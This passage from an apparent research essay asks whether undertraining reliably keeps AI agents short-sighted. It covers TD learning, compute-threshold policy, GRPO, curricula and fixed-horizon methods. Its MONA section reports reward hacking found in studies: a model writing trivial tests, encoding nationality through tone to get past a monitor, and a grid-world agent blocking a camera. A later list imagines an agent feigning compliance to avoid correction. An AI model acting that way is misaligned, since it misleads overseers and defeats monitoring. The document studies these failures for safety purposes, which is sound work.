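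The average also hides sudden jumps. Replacing one-step targets with 10-step targets moves the boundary in the corridor ten times farther out with the same number of sweeps. Anyone relying on the old boundary would lose that protection as soon as developers adopted the new method, even if compute didn't increase. A budget set in dollars becomes outdated even faster because hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that hardware performance at the same price grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

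### Limits on training compute as policy

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) address AI systems that people cannot safely test. They propose that regulators prohibit the development of long-term planning agents trained with enough resources that they could have dangerous capabilities. Osogami describes long-term planning agents as planning over long periods far more effectively than people do. The corridor agent passes every test until it switches, which shows why the proposal is based on training resources instead of behaviour.

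The proposal needs a figure for how much training is enough to produce a capable long-term planner. Osogami points out that Cohen and colleagues don't give a figure, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. To set the figure, a regulator would need to know the least training that could produce such a planner using the best method available to anyone. The corridor formula can't supply this because it gives only how much training one method needs.

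The regulator would also have to count all the training behind an agent's weights, whoever did it. OpenAI Five shows how easily part of the total can go uncounted. Berner and colleagues explain that they could have restarted from scratch after five months instead of using surgery. The project would have used just as much compute, but the usual count would have left out the first five months.

Existing compute thresholds are set for much larger systems than OpenAI Five. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers recommend 10²⁶ as the mark of a dangerous frontier model. Adjusting OpenAI Five's network took about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,500 of the higher threshold. A threshold for general-purpose models therefore wouldn't stop a developer from training a specialised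 agent with a horizon of thousands of steps.

Even general-purpose models now take much less compute to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. BackslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and considers it very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods might cut that to 10²⁶. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ would have stopped a developer from matching that model with the older methods, but would barely stop one using the newer methods.

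A regulator could set a limit 100 times below the dangerous level as a safety margin, but at sixfold progress a year, someone could match that level without exceeding the limit after about 2.6 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* concludes that monitoring has to cover more and more compute over time, or start with a very large share of it.

Developers could instead agree on limits based on a model's measured abilities, which would automatically account for better algorithms. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. But a developer could then use reinforcement learning to train a model within the limit on much longer tasks without changing its pretraining loss.

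Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement, and raise the limit only gradually, as people establish that slightly shorter sequences carry very low risk. A limit of 100 steps would keep the corridor agent from walking the last 150 steps unsupervised, however much training it had received. But the person checking on it at step 100 still has to recognise where it is going, and in a computer network a single action can start a program that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

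## Does the limit apply to language-model agents?

Many of the agents that a cap on unsupervised actions would cover are language models that use software tools. Such an agent reads the record of its task so far, writes reasoning and a command, reads the result, and continues until it submits its work. The mainstream training method for these agents doesn't pass value back one step at a time, so the slow boundary in the corridor explains little about how far ahead they look. Long tasks are still harder for them to learn than short ones, but for other reasons.

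### One score for the whole attempt

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a checker scores a finished attempt, for example by running tests on a program or comparing an answer with the known one. The learner then credits that score to everything the model wrote. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The checker gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
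3. The learner subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to make every token in an above-average attempt more likely, and every token in a below-average attempt less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so every token in the successful attempts gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25. Some versions then rescale these numbers. *R-HORIZON* (2025), which uses GRPO to train reasoning models, notes that the method removes PPO's value function. The formula also has no discount factor, so a token 10,000 places before the end gets as much credit as the last one. In the corridor, a one-step learner with α = 0.1 would need about 100,000 sweeps to carry a reward that far, while GRPO does it in one update.

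The credit is crude, though, because when an attempt goes wrong near the end, the update also discourages the good steps before it. Only averaging over many attempts can correct this. If all eight attempts fail, they all match the average, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens in 75% of groups for a task that the model solves 3.6% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found throughout that a single score at the end is less informative the longer the task, and that researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps.

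As with the digit learner, these problems make an undertrained agent bad at long tasks without necessarily making it short-sighted. A language model given too little reinforcement learning still behaves much as it did before that training. It may well aim for the distant outcome but make a mistake on the way.

### Agents with a value function

Some developers do train a value function, usually called a critic or value model. In the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), who lead the London company General Reasoning, give two main reasons to do so. A critic reduces the noise in credit assignment, and it lets training continue while a long attempt is still running.

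The second reason matters more as tasks get longer, because expensive hardware would otherwise sit idle until the agents finish. Developers can start training on the attempts that finish first, but the model will have changed by the time the slow ones finish. In Taylor and Taylor's experience, attempts up to eight updates out of date are normally acceptable. Attempts that last weeks could fall much further behind. The alternative is to train on the part of an attempt completed so far and have the critic estimate how it will end.

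Training on pieces of a task, with a critic estimating the value of what remains, is bootstrapping, so it brings back the slow spread of value and any errors in the critic. But the chain of updates is short. If a task takes 30 days and the developer trains on one-day pieces, information about the final result needs at most about 30 successive updates to reach the first day. OpenAI Five learned successfully with a chain about ten times as long.

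The critic's starting values can also be informative. Ross Taylor describes unpublished work at Meta in which his team initialised the critic from a strong model that already classified answers as right or wrong. Such a critic can assign a higher value to a promising attempt before its first update. The second premise of the corridor argument, that the starting values contain no information about distant rewards, therefore doesn't hold for it.

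### What pretraining supplies

Before any reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which teaches it a lot about how companies and projects develop over years. The model can explain that a firm without backups will lose data if a disk fails two years later, although no training episode lasted two years. When asked to set up a server, it may schedule backups even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

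The corridor argument assumes that the agent starts with a value table of zeros or acts at random. A pretrained agent is more like the robot that already walks past 99% of the side doors, for which planning one step ahead was enough. With little reinforcement learning, the agent keeps this pretrained behaviour, although it can know how to reach a distant outcome without having the goal of reaching it.

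### Longer tasks are still harder to learn

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions success required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute the instability to exploration, since a model rarely finds a long sequence of correct actions by chance, and to the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit.

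Reducing the horizon stabilized training and improved performance on long tasks. Developers can shorten the horizon with macro-actions, where one decision triggers several actions, or by splitting a task into subgoals. Models trained on reduced horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks. Kim and colleagues, like Myers and colleagues, call this horizon generalization.

Task length is therefore a bottleneck, but a developer short of compute would probably choose shorter tasks anyway. If training on short tasks also transfers better to long ones, limited compute doesn't keep the agent's horizon short.

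However, transfer can fail badly. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan et al., 2026) tests models on chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables of data, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, the model sees all the tables produced so far and two possible next operations, one of them correct. It picks one and writes the command, which ordinary software runs. The model may make up to twice as many calls as the chain requires, so it can recover from some mistakes.

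They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 200 four-step chains. The table shows how many of 20 test tasks it solved, alongside results for models trained on tasks of the same length as the test tasks.

| Steps in the task | Trained on 4 steps | Trained on 4 steps, irrelevant tables hidden in the test | Trained on tasks of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 20 |
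| 8 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 0 | 18 | 17 |

The four-step model had learned how to choose an operation, and its apparent limit came from having more tables on the screen than in training. With every table visible, it solved 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. After the fourth step of the 16-step tasks, it picked the right operation only 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. This rose to 98.3% when the display hid the contents of the tables it didn't need.

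Hiding the tables also gave the model a hint, because the display showed only the inputs of the correct operation. Nie and colleagues tried naming the relevant tables while still showing all of them, which helped, but less than hiding the irrelevant ones. They also trained models on 16-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden. In each of three training runs, the model solved all 50 test tasks when those tables were hidden and none when every table was shown. The tasks were equally long in both tests, so length cannot explain the difference.

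Because this was supervised training, which gave the model the correct action at every step, it doesn't test exploration or credit assignment, and it has no bearing on how fast value spreads. It does show how unreliable a measured limit can be. With the full display, the model had an η of 0.25 at the first doubling. With another display, the same weights gave at least 0.9 at each doubling. A test using only the full display would have put the model's limit below 16 steps, but changing the surrounding software raised the measured limit without further training.

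A larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 16 of 20 tasks at 16 steps with no training on these tasks. Before its fine-tuning, the small model solved only 2 of 20 at four steps. The models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show why the larger one did better, but its advantage came from earlier, general training.

### Building long tasks out of short ones

Developers have ways around the bottleneck. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined primary-school maths problems into chains where each answer is used in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy the wallet sets the length of a letter. The model receives a reward only if its final answer is right.

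The main model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems before this training. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Keeping track of intermediate results is evidently a separate skill. The training started with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 steps at each length.

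| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors were independent | Before training | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The three-problem figure comes from a model trained on chains of up to three problems. Training only on single problems raised the two-problem score to just 39.4%. Long-chain accuracy didn't improve with training only on five-problem chains, or with training on a random mixture of lengths that used as much compute as the curriculum.

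Training on shorter chains first matters because each stage makes the next one learnable. Training on chains of up to three problems raised the score on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains that long. If all four-problem chains were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would rise from 43% to 74%.

Motwani and colleagues prove that a curriculum of gradually longer problem chains can need exponentially fewer samples than training on the full length from the start. For example, suppose a model gets each new problem right half the time until it has practised. If it starts with 20-problem chains, it needs about a million attempts to get its first reward, but if it masters each length before moving on, it needs about two attempts for the first reward at each new length.

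The final scores are still low, and a chain of five school problems fits in one written answer, which is far shorter than most agent tasks. But *R-HORIZON* found similar gains with harder problems and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On chains of eight competition problems, the model scored 11.8% before training, 8.4% after training on single problems, and 50.6% after training on chains of four. Even strong models need this practice. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51% of those chains.

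Agents that use tools need a different kind of curriculum, which limits how many interactions an attempt may take. Too high a limit early in training wastes compute and can make training collapse, because the agent wanders. Most schedules raise the limit at a fixed pace. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set it from the agent's own results instead:

new limit = (1 − α) × old limit + α × (P90 + Δ)

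P90 is the number of interactions within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished. Δ is a small allowance for longer attempts, and α controls how quickly the limit changes. If 90% of successes take 18 interactions or fewer and Δ is 5, the limit moves towards 23, whether it started at 10 or 50. As the agent learns to complete longer tasks, P90 rises, which raises the limit.

Zhang and colleagues found that success on their two benchmarks stopped improving once the limit on interactions passed a certain point, while compute kept growing in proportion to the limit. Their method settled near that point, did better than the fixed schedules, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on one of the benchmarks. The plateau partly reflects the benchmarks, since an agent gains nothing from 50 interactions on a task that needs 20, so it doesn't establish the furthest an agent can plan.

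*KLong* (2026) combines these ideas for tasks that exceed a model's usual memory and time limits. It first trains a model to imitate pieces of long recordings, then uses reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits.

Training on longer examples isn't always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained on the shortest recordings gave up too soon, and agents trained on the longest kept working after they should have stopped. On one simple task, the agent trained on the longest recordings succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent trained on recordings half as long. In other failures, agents trained on the longest recordings had a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the program trying to fix it. Giving up early is perhaps the closest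 example here of short-sightedness from training on short tasks, and the developers removed it by choosing longer recordings.

### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

The usual measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a figure of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, the figure would have reached about six and a half hours by May 2026.

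Agents seem to have done better than that. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The strongest agents had evidently come close to the limit of what the test could reliably measure.

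These figures don't measure how far ahead an agent looks. METR stresses that they describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The number of actions is also a poor guide to how far ahead an agent looks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon an agent uses, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In its running example, an agent takes 98 actions over 22 minutes but makes only two changes to the outside world, one of which is a message to the wrong person.

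An agent can hardly finish a task that takes a skilled programmer a day if it ignores everything beyond the next few steps. It has to choose a design that will suit code it hasn't written yet, and run tests whose benefit comes later. METR counts only tasks that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces, so an agent can't get a long time horizon just by doing many short tasks in a row.

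Agents do much worse where the outcome is uncertain and depends on many decisions. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, they build statistical models and bet on a simulated year of Premier League football, starting with £100,000. Taylor and Taylor report that every frontier model they tested lost money on average. They blame the industry's focus on coding and other tasks with clear procedures, and a shortage of realistic long tasks to train on. Better training environments might fix this, but more compute would not by itself.

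### What varied training favours

Developers usually train language models on many kinds of task, and this variety affects which strategies a limited amount of training reinforces. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets about 10. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 10,000 updates in either case, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

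Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a mathematical framework for why particular traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds a trade-off in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows a power law.

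This matters for the argument from undertraining because planning ahead also works in many environments. Checking for later problems helps in programming, research and customer service, so a small training budget spread over many tasks could reinforce it more than it reinforces any narrow habit. An agent that seeks reward also has a reason to look ahead as far as the events that determine its score. If each of those tasks takes an hour and is scored at the end, all 10,000 updates favour looking an hour ahead.

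## Is a shortage of training as dependable as a short-horizon objective?

In the long corridor, the agent at first took a small nearby reward, but with more training learned to walk past it. An agent whose objective counts only the next few steps would keep taking the nearby reward however long it trained, because walking on would never improve its score. Until the first agent switches, both make the same choices, so a tester can't tell them apart by watching.

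Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, offer terms for this difference. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the agent's performance, and pursued if the agent behaves that way. It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. Undertraining leaves the incentive to seek distant rewards revealed but not yet pursued, whereas a short-horizon objective is meant to hide it. Krueger and colleagues warn that behaviour alone may not show which incentives are revealed, because an agent can fail to pursue a revealed incentive through limited capacity, too little training or chance.

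### A horizon that more training can't extend

Lowering γ is the usual way to shorten an objective, but it doesn't set a hard limit. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps only 0.003% of its value, but a prize of a million coins at that distance would still be worth about 30 coins.

Fixed-horizon TD learning does set a hard limit. In this method, which De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) develop in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, the learner keeps a separate value function for each horizon h from 1 to H. V¹ estimates the next reward, V² the next two rewards, and so on. The update is

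Vʰ(Sₜ) ← Vʰ(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γVʰ⁻¹(Sₜ₊₁) − Vʰ(Sₜ)]

and V⁰ is zero everywhere. Each value function therefore learns from the one with the next shorter horizon, and none learns from itself.

If the corridor agent uses H = 100, the value of cell 120 in V¹⁰⁰ depends on cell 119 in V⁹⁹, which depends on cell 118 in V⁹⁸, and so on. The chain ends at cell 20 in V⁰, which is always zero, so it never reaches the reward. For cells within 100 steps of the reward, the chain does reach it, and learning follows the same coin-toss formula as before. The table uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999.

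| Distance from reward | Ordinary TD, 1,000 sweeps | Ordinary TD, 10,000 sweeps | Fixed horizon, 1,000 sweeps | Fixed horizon, 10,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.467 | 0.906 | 0.467 | 0.906 |
| 120 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 0 | 0 |

After 1,000 sweeps the two learners are almost identical. After 10,000, the ordinary learner has learned nearly the full value of cell 120, while the fixed-horizon learner has still learned none of it. A developer could add value functions for horizons 101 to 200, which would learn from the existing ones, but further training alone would not add them.

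De Asis and colleagues used fixed horizons for stability rather than safety. When a network learns from another policy's data and bootstraps from its own estimates, its values can grow without limit. Fixed horizons remove the feedback loop that causes this, but they require H updates per step instead of one. Ten-step targets would cut the work for H = 100 to about 19 operations per step, but De Asis and colleagues note that an agent that is also improving its policy may not be able to make this saving without approximations.

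The hard limit can fail in a network. Suppose the agent that sees only how bright the lamp at the far end looks has one weight for each horizon. In a 200-cell corridor, if training fits each weight as well as possible, V¹⁰⁰ converges to about 46% of every cell's full value. It then gives cell 120 a value of 0.40 instead of 0, because a single weight can't value the near cells without also valuing the far ones. Search also gets around the limit. An agent in cell 150 that simulates 50 steps and scores the end point with V¹⁰⁰ will find the reward.

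An agent with a short horizon can still complete long tasks. De Asis and colleagues built a slippery maze in which a random action replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1. The shortest route takes 14 steps, and the best policy takes about 62 on average. An agent with a horizon of 8 steps did badly, but one with a horizon of 16 did better than those with 32 or 48, probably because the exit lies just inside a 16-step horizon and longer horizons add mostly noise.

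Shorter horizons can also help when an agent can't see everything that matters. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated random tasks with ten states and two actions, then gave the agent fewer than ten distinct observations, so that some states looked the same. The smallest γ that produced the best policy tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and γ = 0 was enough when every state looked the same.

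Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the largest discount factor (γ = 0.98) worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a smaller γ could do better, and with heavy noise the agent failed at every γ. A longer horizon accounts for more consequences but relies on less certain predictions, and poor observation reduces the benefit. Developers may therefore choose a short horizon for performance alone. Lefebvre and Durand varied the discount factor, not the amount of training, so their results aren't evidence that undertraining would give the same benefit.

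### Scoring each step separately

Farquhar and colleagues take a different approach in MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training credits each action with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't affect this credit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the state, reward and approval of the current step, but not those of later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to influence later steps too.

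MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its developers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In a programming task, a language model wrote ten test cases for a problem, then wrote code that earned a reward for passing those tests. An automatic judge checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code.

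In a loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model signalled nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without that information, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

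Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, allows longer plans. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but the episode ends if a camera sees this. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the released results for neural networks trained by PPO. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, so the evidence about longer plans comes from this toy world.

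The MONA team later started training in Camera Dropbox from a policy that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. Unlike in the corridor, further training made the agent lose a long-range plan it had already learned.

MONA limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled experts and later proved brilliant. They prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval score reflects the value of the best possible play, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the score reflects the value of the expert's play. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well when approval was noisier. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current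 systems.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid long hacks. The first step of a hack may happen to earn its own reward, and the agent can then carry out the rest without having planned it.

The approval score has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turned out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion of the rewritten application with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

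Heath tried to learn the approval score from examples, using one network to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The best run produced no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the low rate of intended behaviour to insufficient training. The absence of hacking is therefore hard to interpret, because the learned approval may have removed the incentive to hack, or the agent may not have trained for long enough to learn any strategy.

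### How a short-horizon objective can still fail

A learner with γ = 0 credits each action only with the reward that immediately follows it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether such a learner always ignores the future, using a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
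| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that ignores the future should always defect, and simple learners with γ = 0 did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst 20% of a group of agents with copies of the best 20%. Many agents began to cooperate, especially in large groups and with frequent copying.

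Far-sighted behaviour also appeared without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10% random actions settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But the previous move depends on the agent's own habits, so an agent that has been defecting usually gets −0.5 for defecting again, and one that has been cooperating usually gets 0 for cooperating again. The learner mixes these experiences, so its value estimates for the two moves can stay almost equal and cooperation can persist.

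Krueger and colleagues largely fixed these failures with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its patience. The fix did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training led to larger changes in who stayed on the service and what they were interested in.

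An agent could also acquire long-term goals even though training rewards only short-term results. The stamp-collecting agents illustrate several ways this might happen:

- "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight", so training may favour the version without a deadline.
- A language model may imitate a person or a fictional character who has long-term goals.
- An agent that cares only about today's stamps may accept some now in return for a payment tomorrow, and then take steps to make sure the payment happens.
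- A judge's forecasts can select for long-range planning, as the robot's supervisor did, and the agent may come to pursue the outcomes that the judge predicts. MONA is open to this by design, because its approval scores reflect the overseer's view of the future.
- An agent that wants only blue stamps will score badly in training because it passes up the others. If it came to care about the distant future, it might collect every colour for now, to avoid correction, and score better. Training might therefore push it towards long-term goals.

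These routes are conjectures, while experiments support the effect of outer loops. The routes apply equally to an undertrained agent with a long-horizon objective, and further training also pushes that agent towards distant rewards.

### Testing a value function

The most direct test is to stop training, run episodes from many distances to a known reward, and compare the learned value at each starting point with the discounted return that follows. Dividing the learned value by the observed return gives the share the agent has learned.

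If rewards arrive at many different delays, the tester can instead estimate how much weight rewards at each delay have in the learned values. In a fully trained agent, a reward t steps away should have a weight near γ^(t−1). If the weights fall to zero after 100 steps, the values reach roughly 100 steps ahead. Values that are too high at long distances are a sign of accumulated error rather than short-sightedness.

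The test episodes have to reach the distant rewards. If the agent always takes the coin, the observed returns will include only the coin, and the agent's values may look accurate. The tester has to steer the agent down the corridor or use recordings of someone who walked the whole way.

A choice test also works when the tester can't read the values. The tester offers the agent a choice between a reward now and a reward of 1 some distance away, and raises the immediate reward until the agent takes it. That amount is how much the agent values the distant reward. If this value drops steeply at some distance, the likely cause is undertraining or a fixed horizon, while a gradual decline suggests discounting. Because the test measures choices, it also picks up any foresight that comes from search or imitating people.

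The tester should also vary the size of the prize. An undertrained agent 120 steps from a prize of 50 would require a payment of about 1, because it has learned 2% of the prize's value. The fixed-horizon agent would assign the prize no value, whatever its size.

The remaining step is to train a copy of the agent for slightly longer and repeat the tests. Another 100 sweeps would raise an ordinary learner's value for cell 110 from 0.14 to 0.46, while the value for a learner with a fixed horizon of 100 would stay at zero. A clear increase in value shows that training is still pushing the agent towards distant rewards. The lack of an increase is weaker evidence of a short-horizon objective, because poor exploration, accumulated error or a shrinking step size could also keep the values from rising.

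People can also check a designed limit by reading the training code, which contains the horizon H or the rule that later rewards don't affect the credit for an action. An undertrained agent's code doesn't show how far ahead its learned values account for rewards.

### Why a low TD error proves little

Developers can easily monitor the TD error during training, but a low error doesn't mean the values are nearly finished. In the corridor after 1,000 sweeps, no cell has a TD error above 0.04, yet cell 150 is still missing almost all of its correct value of 0.86. The shortfall is spread over the 150 cells between the agent and the reward, so each cell's estimate is nearly consistent with its neighbour's.

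Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why this happens in general. They study the Bellman error, which is the expected TD error for a state and action. It equals the error in the current value minus γ times the expected error in the next one:

Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ × Δ(next)

If the current and next value estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors mostly cancel in the Bellman error. If every value is 100 too low and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error has a magnitude of only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

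Missing data make the problem worse. If the recordings of the corridor stop before the reward, a table of zeros has zero TD error. So does any table in which each cell is worth γ times the next one, however large the values are. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever a relevant state-action pair is missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the remaining data. The payoff in deceptive alignment could easily be missing in this way. Zero Bellman error for every state and action does guarantee correct values, but nobody can check every state and action in a large environment.

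In practice, too, a value function can have a lower Bellman error but less accurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for an expert policy on five simulated robot tasks and measured the true values by running the policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moved its estimates towards targets from an older copy of the network. With the noisiest data on the humanoid task, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%. In Park and colleagues' combination lock task, learners with similar TD errors also learned different values.

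Fujimoto and colleagues found that, for a single method trained and tested on data from the policy it was evaluating, value functions with lower Bellman errors usually had lower value errors too. A falling TD error can therefore be a sign of progress within one training run, but it doesn't measure how many steps of future reward the values account for.

### Limited compute as a second safeguard

Limiting compute is easiest to justify as an addition to a short-horizon objective. Most of the ways such an objective can fail require training. An outer loop, for example, needs many rounds of selection, and a smaller budget allows fewer. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, population-based training caused larger shifts in users than ordinary training among learners that were more than 60% accurate, but smaller shifts among less accurate ones. Limiting training might therefore slow a failure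 that the designers did not foresee.

Suppose a short-horizon objective fails in one training run out of 50, and a limit on training stops four out of five of those failures. Only one run in 250 would then produce a far-sighted agent. This assumes the limit works equally well whatever caused the failure. But a pretrained model may already be able to pursue distant outcomes, and a search program can extend short-sighted values whether they came from a fixed horizon or from undertraining. In those cases, limiting training would add little protection.

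Undertraining also makes an agent worse at its job. Heath's best run with learned approval avoided hacking but rarely did the task, so developers would have a strong reason to train the agent further. A well-designed short horizon creates less of this pressure, because developers can train the agent until it performs well without lengthening its horizon.
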